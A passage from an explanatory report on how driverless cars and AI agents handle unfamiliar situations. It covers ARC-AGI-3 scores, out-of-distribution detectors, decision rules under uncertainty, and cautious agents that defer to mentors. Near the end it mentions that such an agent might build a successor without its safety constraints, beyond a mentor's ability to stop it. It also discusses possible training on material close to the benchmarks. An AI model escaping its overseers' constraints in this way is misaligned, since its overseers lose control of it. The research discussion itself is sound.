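$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. A system that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that it failed 37% of the games.

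| Model | Date | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | No tools; each reply carries over to the next turn | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Official harness | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Official harness | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The scores for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

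These features make a large difference. Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with similar features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes two different tests. Astra's score on the shared harness is 62.7%.

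The higher figure is still useful because developers of autonomous systems would normally let them use all the available memory, and these features were not made specially for the games. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### What success in the games shows

The results are strong evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules and goals from experience. Six months earlier, the best models had scored almost nothing. The scores also come from unpublished games that ARC Prize deliberately made different from the public ones. Anyone who took Lehman and colleagues to mean that large models cannot handle such tasks would now have to revise that view.

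It is less clear how unfamiliar the games were to the later models. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on its correct solutions. After enough training, a new puzzle is close to one the model has practised. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard number for each colour, although the prompt hadn't mentioned this numbering.

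The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games but don't prove it, and one game is weak evidence.

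People also rely on familiar ideas. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the public games, then compared 144 of their successful attempts with 119 by AI systems using specially built harnesses. People drew analogies with things outside the game in about 26% of attempts, and the AI systems did so in about 22%. One system recognised that a game resembled the electronic puzzle Lights Out. So a game can be new as a whole but made largely of familiar parts, like a house on a lorry.

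The AI systems also accepted many wrong conclusions about the rules on the way to winning. Liu and colleagues counted 593, or about five per successful attempt, and found later corrections for 451 of them. In the games, a mistake usually adds a few moves, and a player can restart a level, but a car that wrongly treats deep water as passable may not get another attempt.

The games are easier than the road in other ways too. Nothing changes until the player acts, so a model can think for as long as it needs. ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Every game has a solution, and the software signals when the player has found it, whereas a car at the junction receives no signal of whether driving over a fire hose was a success.

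### Generating rare scenes

Engineers can also try to create the cases that their recordings lack. Lehman and colleagues suggest using a language model to propose rare but realistic situations and add them to a simulator by editing its code. Engineers can also use a world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what a car's sensors will show next. It can generate video of situations that nobody filmed.

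New combinations are the easiest to produce. A world model that has learned from videos of lorries and houses might generate a house on a lorry, even if none of the videos show one. But if it reproduces the frequencies in its data, it will generate rare events rarely. A prompt such as "a house blocks the junction" solves this, but only for events that someone has already thought of.

The prompt can come from a language model, whose training text may include descriptions of house moves that the car's designers never read. Generated scenes are probably most useful for this reason, since they can train a car on an event that somebody has described but the car has never encountered.

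Generating an event with the right consequences is harder. If no recording shows water stalling an engine, a world model might generate a video of a car driving through 60 cm of water and out the other side, as cars do with puddles. Training on that video would teach an autonomous car that floods are harmless. An engineer who knows that water stalls engines could reject the video, but would then be supplying the knowledge missing from the recordings. Engineers could not tell a correct video from a wrong one if nobody knew the consequence.

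A simulator built from physical rules can go further. Liu and colleagues suggest that designers of future tests specify how small parts behave and let larger effects emerge from their interactions. Similarly, a simulator that includes water, air intakes and combustion could stall an engine in a flood, even if nobody had written a rule about floods. It can produce events its makers didn't expect, but only ones that follow from the mechanisms they included. A world model could learn some of those mechanisms from data. If a mechanism is missing from its data and its prompts, the model could produce the resulting event only by accident, and an engineer might well discard the video as a mistake.

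Lehman and colleagues note that training directly on the scenes is still anticipate-and-train, because the car practises on cases that a person or a program has already devised. They propose using the scenes as a test instead. Engineers would train many different policies that all drive well in ordinary conditions, then discard those that fail in unusual scenes kept out of training. A policy that passes has coped with something it never practised. With 1,000 policies, however, some will pass by luck, so the engineers need fresh scenes to test the survivors.

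## Detecting an unfamiliar situation

A driverless car will probably meet scenes that its training didn't cover, however engineers train it. They can add a detector, a program that gives each scene a familiarity score and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. Detectors work well on some kinds of unfamiliar scenes and badly on others. If unfamiliar scenes are rare enough, nearly all the alarms are false.

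### Three tasks with similar names

Researchers use three terms for detecting unfamiliar situations, often interchangeably. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the broadest definition. It defines out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as finding inputs drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution, where the meaning of "distribution" depends on the application.

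| Task | Question | At the intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty detection | Does this belong to the one kind of thing in the training data? | Is this an ordinary junction scene? |
| Open-set recognition | Which listed class is this, or is it none of them? | Is this object a car, a lorry, a cyclist or something else? |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Does this input come from a different distribution? | The recordings all come from dry days. Does this scene come from somewhere else? |

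Most out-of-distribution (OOD) research concerns semantic shift, where inputs belong to new classes, so in practice it is close to open-set recognition. A change that does not affect the correct labels, such as rain, is called covariate shift. Both kinds of shift count as OOD, but a car that raised an alarm whenever it rained would be of little use.

Detecting rare cases is different from detecting out-of-distribution inputs. An ambulance crossing against a red light may come from the tail of the training distribution, in which case an out-of-distribution detector that flags it has, by the strict definition, raised a false alarm.

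### How detectors produce a score

The simplest detectors use a classifier's own confidence. The classifier's last layer produces a number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities as the score. They found that this score tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs and mistakes than for correct answers. But the probabilities of the listed classes add up to 1 whatever the input is. If a house on a lorry happens to produce logits of 6, 1 and 0 for "stops", "stops late" and "drives through", "stops" gets a probability of 99%, so the system raises no alarm. *CORE* (2026) calls this a blind spot of every method that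 uses only the logits.

Other detectors use the layer before the logits, where the network has turned the image into a list of numbers called features. Engineers store the features of the training images, and the detector measures how far the new image's features *f* are from them. It can use the distance to the *k*-th nearest training image, or the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

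$$d^2 = \min_c \,(f - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. Suppose one feature typically varies by 1 and another, unrelated to it, by 10. A value 5 away from the average then counts as a distance of 5 on the first feature, but only 0.5 on the second.

Engineers can also train several networks on the same recordings, from different random starting points, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliarity. They usually measure disagreement as the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. Suppose two networks both give "stops" and "drives through" a probability of one half. The averaged prediction and each individual prediction then have an uncertainty of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. If instead one network is certain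 of "stops" and the other is certain of "drives through", the averaged prediction is the same, but each network's uncertainty is 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit.

To build a density detector, engineers train a generative model to estimate a probability density over whole images. The detector raises an alarm when a new image has a low density, so it doesn't need a classifier.

### Density models that preferred unfamiliar images

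A model can assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to new images of the kind it was trained on. This weakens the case for using density, which had looked like the most principled approach. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, then tested it on photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. The model scored 2.39 bits per dimension on the house numbers and 3.46 on new CIFAR-10 photographs, where a lower figure means a higher density.

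Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. Averaged on a log scale, the model's density for house numbers was about 10<sup>994</sup> times its density for the kind of photograph it was trained on. An alarm triggered by low density would have flagged the photographs of dogs but not the house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect with two other types of generative model and several other pairs of image collections. The effect did not occur in reverse. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images. Their explanation is that the density depends on the average and variance of the pixel values. House-number images have a similar average to CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they lie nearer the middle of the distribution. Like the blurred average image, they have high density but fall outside the typical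 set, which contains most ordinary images.

Later researchers tried to fix the method by testing whether an image's density is typical rather than high, or by correcting for the image's complexity. Others traced the failure to the design of particular models. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is more basic, because a density model gives only an input's density under the familiar distribution. To judge whether the input is unfamiliar, a detector must compare that density with the input's density under the unfamiliar distribution.

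They illustrate this with familiar values from a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar values from one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same probability density, although −2 is far more likely than 2 to be familiar. If we draw one familiar and one unfamiliar value, the perfect model gives the familiar one the higher density about 86% of the time. Researchers call this percentage the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%. A model centred far to the left would fit the familiar values badly, but its AUROC would be 92%. Improving a density model therefore doesn't necessarily improve detection. When Li and colleagues deliberately worsened a density model of image features, detection steadily improved.

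### When detection can be learned

A detector usually has to learn from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives the theorems in full. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the best rule in its family. The same algorithm must do this for every pairing of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

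Detection is not learnable in general if familiar and unfamiliar situations can produce the same data. For example, the same picture of an empty junction could come from an ordinary day or from a day when a bridge has collapsed round the corner. Whether the detector should accept the picture depends on how often each kind of day produces it, but the training data contain no days with a collapsed bridge.

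Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- the family of rules has limited complexity, as neural networks of a fixed size usually do,
- there is no limit on how many different inputs its rules can accept as familiar, and
- for every input, at least one rule in the family rejects it.

Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the unfamiliar data may lie in those gaps.

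When familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the family of detection rules contains nearly every possible rule. A digital camera meets the first requirement. One algorithm that works in theory memorises every training image and rejects everything else. Its false-alarm rate is the missing mass, which shrinks towards zero as recordings accumulate. But to guarantee a rate below 1% for every distribution, the engineers would need more recordings than there are possible images, far more than anyone could collect.

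Fang and colleagues also consider the case in which designers have only finitely many familiar distributions in mind. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each familiar distribution, a single rule can do nearly as well as possible both at handling the familiar data and at rejecting every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

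These results concern the worst case, and a modest assumption can make detection easier. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume that all unfamiliar data lie more than a known distance from all familiar data. A detector can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer with more examples, although the number of examples needed has a fixed limit only if the familiar data occupy a region of limited size. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because benchmarks happen to have helpful properties like this separation. Using this approach on the road would require a measure of distance that puts every unfamiliar scene far from the familiar ones.

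### The charge that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues extend their criticism from density models to nearly all common detectors. A confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its listed labels to give, and a feature distance measures whether the input's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, and nothing in a classifier's training requires it to learn features that would reveal the difference.

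In one experiment, a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart was shown dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Confidence also fails in the other direction, because a classifier can be uncertain about photographs that show objects from several of its classes at once, even though they come from the training distribution.

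The obvious ways to detect unfamiliar inputs work only in some cases. Disagreement between models can signal an unfamiliar input, but it shrinks as familiar data accumulate, because fewer models fit the data, and unfamiliar inputs don't become any less common. Adding an "anything else" class works if its examples resemble what the system later encounters. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Detection improves slowly as networks get larger. On a difficult test, even a classifier trained on both the familiar and the unfamiliar images could not fully separate them using the features of a very large network.

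If, as the learnability theorems suggest, familiar data alone can't settle whether an input comes from a different distribution, every detector has to use a substitute test, and its usefulness depends on how well that test works. A driverless car may not need to identify unfamiliar inputs exactly, but it does need to detect when its predictions are unreliable. This is partly why Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their score on misclassified images as well as unfamiliar ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) research counts an alarm at a confusing but familiar scene as an error, yet that alarm could be useful to the car. The car doesn't need an alarm for a new model of lorry if it predicts the lorry correctly.

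This reply justifies using confidence scores where they predict mistakes. It doesn't help when a classifier confidently mislabels an unlisted object, which is the case that most concerns Li and colleagues.

### Recent benchmark results

Researchers often set a detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) did this with 21 detectors and eight image classifiers. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet itself, where the researchers found 655 images that carried one of its 1,000 labels but showed something else, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray.

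The best combination accepted 64.4% of these images as familiar. The images are unusually hard because they had already got past ImageNet's human checks. With one strong classifier and the best detector for each test, the share accepted was 1.2% for a collection of unfamiliar plants, 16.9% for a general test called NINCO and 65.0% for the new images. A single figure for how well detectors work therefore means little unless readers know how closely the unfamiliar things resemble the familiar ones.

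Models that match images with words were better at detecting unfamiliar images when Rozumnyi and colleagues gave them names for things outside the list of known classes. The detector compares how well an image matches the listed names and the outside names. When a language model suggested 20 close relatives of each listed class as outside names, the best model still accepted about 51% of the unfamiliar images as familiar. When the researchers supplied the 522 correct names instead, the figure fell to 6.0%. The models could therefore separate most of the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones, but only if somebody listed what the unfamiliar images showed. Engineers could use the same method to detect a house on a lorry once they had thought of that possibility.

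Published results can also make detectors look better than they are, because engineers may tune a detector on some images from an unfamiliar collection and test it on others from the same collection. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested detection when the collection was entirely new to the detector.

| Detector | Familiar data | AUROC, usual test | AUROC, new collection |
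|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule fitted to features | ImageNet | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| No tuning on unfamiliar data | ImageNet | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Linear rule fitted to features | CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.7% |
| No tuning on unfamiliar data | CIFAR-100 | 80.8% | 80.8% |

The fitted detector did worse on CIFAR-100 than a detector without that tuning, because it had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single setting on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results. A company that trains a detector on fallen trees and sofas should therefore test it on other objects before relying on it to detect something unfamiliar, such as a house.

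Flawed tests can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark that included a class from the training data among its "unfamiliar" images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. A detector that works well with one model may also work poorly with another. In a comparison of 56 models, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) attributes over 20% of the variation in performance to interactions between particular detectors and models.

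### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm at 5% of familiar ones. If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a million scenes contain

- 100 unfamiliar scenes, of which the detector catches 95, and
- 999,900 familiar scenes, which produce 49,995 false alarms.

The probability that an alarm is correct is therefore

$$\frac{95}{95 + 49{,}995} \approx 0.0019,$$

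or about 0.2%. A car that judged one scene a second would have about 180 false alarms an hour and meet an unfamiliar scene about every 2.8 hours.

An alarm still multiplies the chance that a scene is unfamiliar by 19, and the absence of an alarm lowers that chance to about one in 190,000. But for half the alarms to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.01% without missing more unfamiliar scenes.

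Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their errors were independent. The pair would catch about 90% of unfamiliar scenes and raise false alarms on 0.25% of familiar ones, and about 3.5% of its alarms would be correct. But two detectors that use the same network's features will often make the same mistakes. Checking several video frames in a row has a similar weakness, because a shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably still be there in the next.

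The standard benchmark figures don't show this problem, because neither AUROC nor the share of unfamiliar images accepted depends on how rare those images are. With the best result on the ImageNet errors, the detector would catch 49 of the 100 unfamiliar scenes, and about 0.1% of its alarms would be correct. Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the car does after each one.

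### Hidden changes to Monopoly

An image benchmark measures whether a detector can detect unfamiliar inputs, but not whether detecting them helps a system act. DARPA, the American defence research agency, studied both in its SAIL-ON programme. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the programme defined novelty as a situation that violates assumptions in an agent's model of the world. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that some teams devised the novelties, which ranged from new objects to new rules and goals, while others built agents to cope with them.

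*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that played Monopoly in trials of 100 games against three standard opponents. An independent team changed something in one of the games and kept the change for the rest of the trial, without telling the agent's developers what changes were possible. The agent tracked quantities such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, and updated its estimate of each move's value when those quantities changed. It got credit for detecting a change only if it had raised no false alarm earlier in the trial.

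| Change to the game | Trials with correct detection | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% |
| New classes of object or action, hard | 48% | 28.9% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents, medium | 90% | 94.4% |
| Changed attributes, hard | 75% | 61.5% |
| Changed positions or colour sets, hard | 32% | 81.6% |

Detecting a change more often did not mean winning more games after it. The agent missed most of the hard changes to the board's layout but won more games than before. It detected the hard new classes more often, but its win rate fell sharply. The best rival won 43.2% of games with those classes, though no rival detected them in more than 24% of trials.

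The table doesn't show what caused each result, since a change can hurt the opponents as well as the agent. The agent's task was also easier than a car's in one respect, because the game gave it some of the changed values directly, while a car has to infer them from its sensors.

### Familiar scenes with new consequences

A novelty matters if it changes the car's best action. A strange statue beside the junction may produce an extreme familiarity score without changing the expected losses from going and waiting. A house in the lane may produce a similar score and make going disastrous. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, so the car also needs some model of what the object could do, even a crude one that treats anything large in the lane as an obstacle.

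An unfamiliar situation is harder to detect when it looks familiar. A detector that uses only the image can't flag a water-filled hole without also flagging a puddle that looks the same. Lowering the detector's threshold would make the car stop at every puddle.

Some changes can be detected only over many observations. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) gives the example of a die that becomes heavily biased. Every roll still shows a number from 1 to 6, so no single roll is unfamiliar. But if the die lands on six half the time, 60 rolls will produce about 30 sixes instead of about 10. For this reason, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had their Monopoly agent keep a running estimate of the dice probabilities.

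A car can similarly compare its predictions with what happens. Suppose the council resurfaces a road with a material that looks ordinary but has half the usual grip. The first time the car brakes gently, it slows less than its model predicted, so it can leave more room before the next junction. This comparison comes too late for the water-filled hole, because the car only detects the wrong prediction when its axle breaks.

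## Choosing an action when the outcomes are unknown

A driverless car that detects an unfamiliar scene still has to choose an action. The usual calculation weights each outcome by its probability, but in an unfamiliar scene the probabilities are missing or unreliable. Decision theorists have proposed rules that don't require probabilities, computer scientists have designed learning agents that avoid or ask about what they don't know, and engineers keep reserves and limit speeds. Each approach still depends on some knowledge of what could go wrong, though that knowledge may be implicit.

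### Worst cases and regrets

Suppose a car is approaching a dip in the road at night that may have water in it. The payoffs in the table are invented, and higher is better.

| Action | Clear road | Shallow water | Deep water | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | 5 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Slow | 8 | 6 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, picks the action whose worst payoff is highest. It is the same as maxmin expected utility when every possible probability is allowed. Here it picks stopping, because the worst payoff from stopping is 0.

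Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. The regret of an action in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. On a clear road the best payoff is 10, so slowing has a regret of 2 and stopping a regret of 10. In deep water the best payoff is 0, so proceeding has a regret of 100. The rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is again stopping.

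Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different actions. If proceeding on a clear road were worth 1,000 and slowing down were worth 990, a car using maximin would still stop. A car using minimax regret would slow down, because stopping on a clear road would give up 1,000.

Now suppose the designers realise they left out a state in which a fire engine is close behind and cannot get past. In that state, the payoffs are −5 for proceeding, −20 for slowing and −200 for stopping.

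| Action | Worst payoff, four states | Largest regret, four states |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −100 | 100 |
| Slow | −60 | 60 |
| Stop | −200 | 195 |

Both rules now choose slowing. Stopping had looked safe only because the table had included no state in which it was dangerous. Maximin guards against the worst entry in the table, which may be much better than the worst thing that can happen on the road. Even the longer table is incomplete, since it has no column for a fire engine behind the vehicle and deep water ahead.

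Minimax regret also depends on the list of actions. Suppose we add "speed up" to the example with the first three states, worth 70 on a clear road (perhaps the car is carrying an urgent delivery) and −200 in any water. Nobody should choose it, since its largest regret is 206. But adding it raises the largest regret of stopping from 10 to 70 and that of slowing only from 60 to 62, so the rule switches from stopping to slowing. Maximin still chooses stopping. In *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) warn that analysts who shorten the list of options to a manageable number may leave out important ones.

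### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for problems with far too many states for a table, such as planning a region's water supply when experts disagree about the future climate. It has four steps:

1. Participants list the uncertain factors, the available actions and the measures of success, and build a model that connects them.
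2. A computer runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors.
3. An algorithm searches for conditions that the plan's failures have in common.
4. The participants compare plans, revise them to deal with those conditions, and test them again.

Planners using this approach start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails. They can then discuss whether those futures are plausible enough to matter, without agreeing on a probability for every other future. Traditionally, planners agree on a forecast first and then look for the best plan.

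Suppose engineers test the policy "slow down for any water" in 10,000 simulated approaches, varying the depth, the grip and the distance to the vehicle behind. The policy fails in 600 of them, and in 550 of those failures the water is deeper than 30 cm and a vehicle is less than 10 metres behind. The engineers could have the car start slowing earlier when another vehicle is close behind. They should not conclude that the policy would fail in 6% of real approaches, because they chose how often each combination appeared in the simulation.

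This method can reveal a harmful combination that nobody had considered, but only among factors in the model. If the simulator has no emergency vehicles, a million runs won't show that blocking one is dangerous. Inviting people with different knowledge to the first step helps, because a firefighter, for example, would probably mention fire engines.

### Info-gap theory and the best estimate

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how wrong an estimate can be before an action gives an unacceptable result. The planner starts with a best estimate $\tilde{u}$ and a limit $L_c$ on the acceptable loss, then considers a widening range of values around the estimate. The robustness of action *a* is the widest range in which its loss never exceeds the limit:

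$$\hat{\alpha}(a) = \max\{\alpha : L(a,u) \leq L_c \text{ whenever } |u - \tilde{u}| \leq \alpha\}.$$

The planner chooses the action with the greatest robustness.

Suppose the car estimates that the water is 10 cm deep. Proceeding has a loss of 0.3 per centimetre, while slowing has a loss of 2 plus 0.2 per centimetre. If the largest acceptable loss is 9, proceeding is acceptable up to 30 cm and slowing up to 35 cm. Their robustness, the margin above the estimated depth, is 20 cm and 25 cm, so the car slows. If the largest acceptable loss is 5, proceeding is acceptable up to about 16.7 cm and slowing only up to 15 cm, so the car proceeds. The planner doesn't need a probability for any depth, but the choice depends on how much loss is acceptable.

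The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that the method searches only around the estimate, although its supporters recommend it for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be badly wrong. The search ends at the first failure, so nothing further away affects the answer. Suppose one plan fails only when the water is between 16 and 18 cm deep, and another fails at every depth above 17 cm. If the estimate is 10 cm, their robustness is about 6 and 7 cm, so info-gap theory favours the second. If the water is actually 50 cm deep, only the first plan works. Sniedovich also argues that the robustness calculation is a form of Wald's maximin, although Ben-Haim had presented the two as different approaches.

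Ben-Haim and other supporters reply that the range has no fixed limit, so the method does not assume that the estimate is nearly right. They add that a planner who can't identify the worst case can't apply maximin directly, and that ignoring the best available estimate would be odd. These replies explain why the method can be useful, but they don't answer the example, because the method stops widening the range as soon as a plan fails.

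The choice between these positions depends on where the estimate came from. If a depth sensor is rarely wrong by more than 5 cm, it makes sense to search outwards from its reading. If 10 cm is a guess about an unfamiliar road, there is no reason to focus on failures near 10 cm. But trusting the sensor means treating small errors as more likely than large ones, and info-gap theory is supposed to work without that kind of information about probabilities.

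### Treating a reward as a clue

All these rules take the losses or payoffs as given. In a learning agent, they come from a reward function, a formula that scores what the agent does. Its designers may have written the formula without thinking of floods. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the formula as evidence of what its designers wanted in the environments they had in mind, and remain uncertain about what they wanted elsewhere.

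They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. She writes a reward that works well on training maps without lava, and the robot then has to cross a map that contains it.

The robot infers what Alice wants by assuming that designers tend to choose a reward function if it produces the behaviour they want in the training environment, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains. The robot can therefore rule out that Alice likes grass, because her formula kept it off the grass. But her formula would have worked equally well on the training maps whether she hated lava or loved it, so the robot learns nothing about which is true.

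A robot that is uncertain about lava may still cross it. Suppose each square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. A short cut crosses three of these squares, and a detour is worth −5. The short cut is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. A robot that considers the worst case compares −30 with −5 and takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes other ways to make the robot cautious, such as comparing each state's reward with that of a familiar reference point.

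The robot had a ready-made indicator for lava in two of the four versions of the experiment. It still avoided the lava in the other two, where it had only raw observations. But the robot must be able to distinguish new terrain from old. If a hole full of water produces the same observations as a puddle, the robot will treat it as a puddle. The robot would also avoid a new footpath as carefully as it avoids lava, since it has no evidence about either.

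The agent can also ask the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the agent asks the designer a series of questions comparing possible reward functions, choosing the questions it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* repeats this process as the agent meets new batches of environments, and has the agent plan cautiously in the meantime. The designer can then tell the agent that footpaths are fine, but the agent needs to ask before it reaches the lava.

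### Pessimism about whole worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the same caution to models of the world. Their agent starts with a countable set of world models, each with a probability, and a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent

1. updates the probability of every model,
2. takes the most probable models until together they have more than a fraction β of the total probability,
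3. finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of those models, and
4. compares this pessimistic value with a guess at what the mentor could achieve.

The agent lets the mentor act if the mentor's estimated value is higher by a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

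The proof works by constructing an extra model for each possible event *E*. This model matches the true world until *E* happens, after which every reward is zero. As long as *E* has not happened, both models fit the evidence equally well, so no amount of experience can make the bad one less probable relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the bad model stays in the set, and causing *E* has a pessimistic value of zero. The probability that the agent never causes *E* first is at least

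$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the true model's initial probability and $c_E$ is the bad model's initial probability divided by the true model's. If these are 0.01 and 0.001, reducing the risk to 1% takes a β of 99.99999%.

In a sense, the agent has a list of every event that a program of limited running time and memory can recognise. No designer has to write out the list, but reasoning about all of it is far beyond any real computer. The guarantee also requires that the set of models include the true world and that the mentor avoid the catastrophe. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cure a disease.

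A later paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), simplifies the design by dropping the search for the worst model. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its initial beliefs allow for a reward as low as −*L*. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it predicts falls to −1 or below. If *L* is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of getting −1,000 from then on is enough to trigger the handover.

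Ebtekar and Cohen allow several mentors and prove how quickly the agent catches up with the best of them. The earlier proof covered only one mentor and gave no rate. Ignoring constants, the agent falls noticeably short of the best mentor in about 10,000 of its first million steps. The mentors need to know only a safe action, not every dangerous one. But the *L* needed to rule out an event doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises it. For a program of 100 bits, *L* would have to be around 10<sup>30</sup>, up to a constant factor, and a larger *L* makes the agent defer to a mentor more readily.

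Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent is not computable and that it still avoids harmless novelty. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop it. They have not yet tested the idea in experiments. In other work, Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell keep an agent's behaviour close to what a human demonstrator would do while it maximises reward.

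### Asking before an irreversible mistake

An agent that learns by trial and error can recover from some mistakes, such as a wrong turn, but not from others, such as driving into a river. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that has tried neither action can't tell which is which, and it can't reverse its choice.

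*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that tries only to avoid catastrophe and can ask a mentor what to do at each step. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of its chances at each step, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

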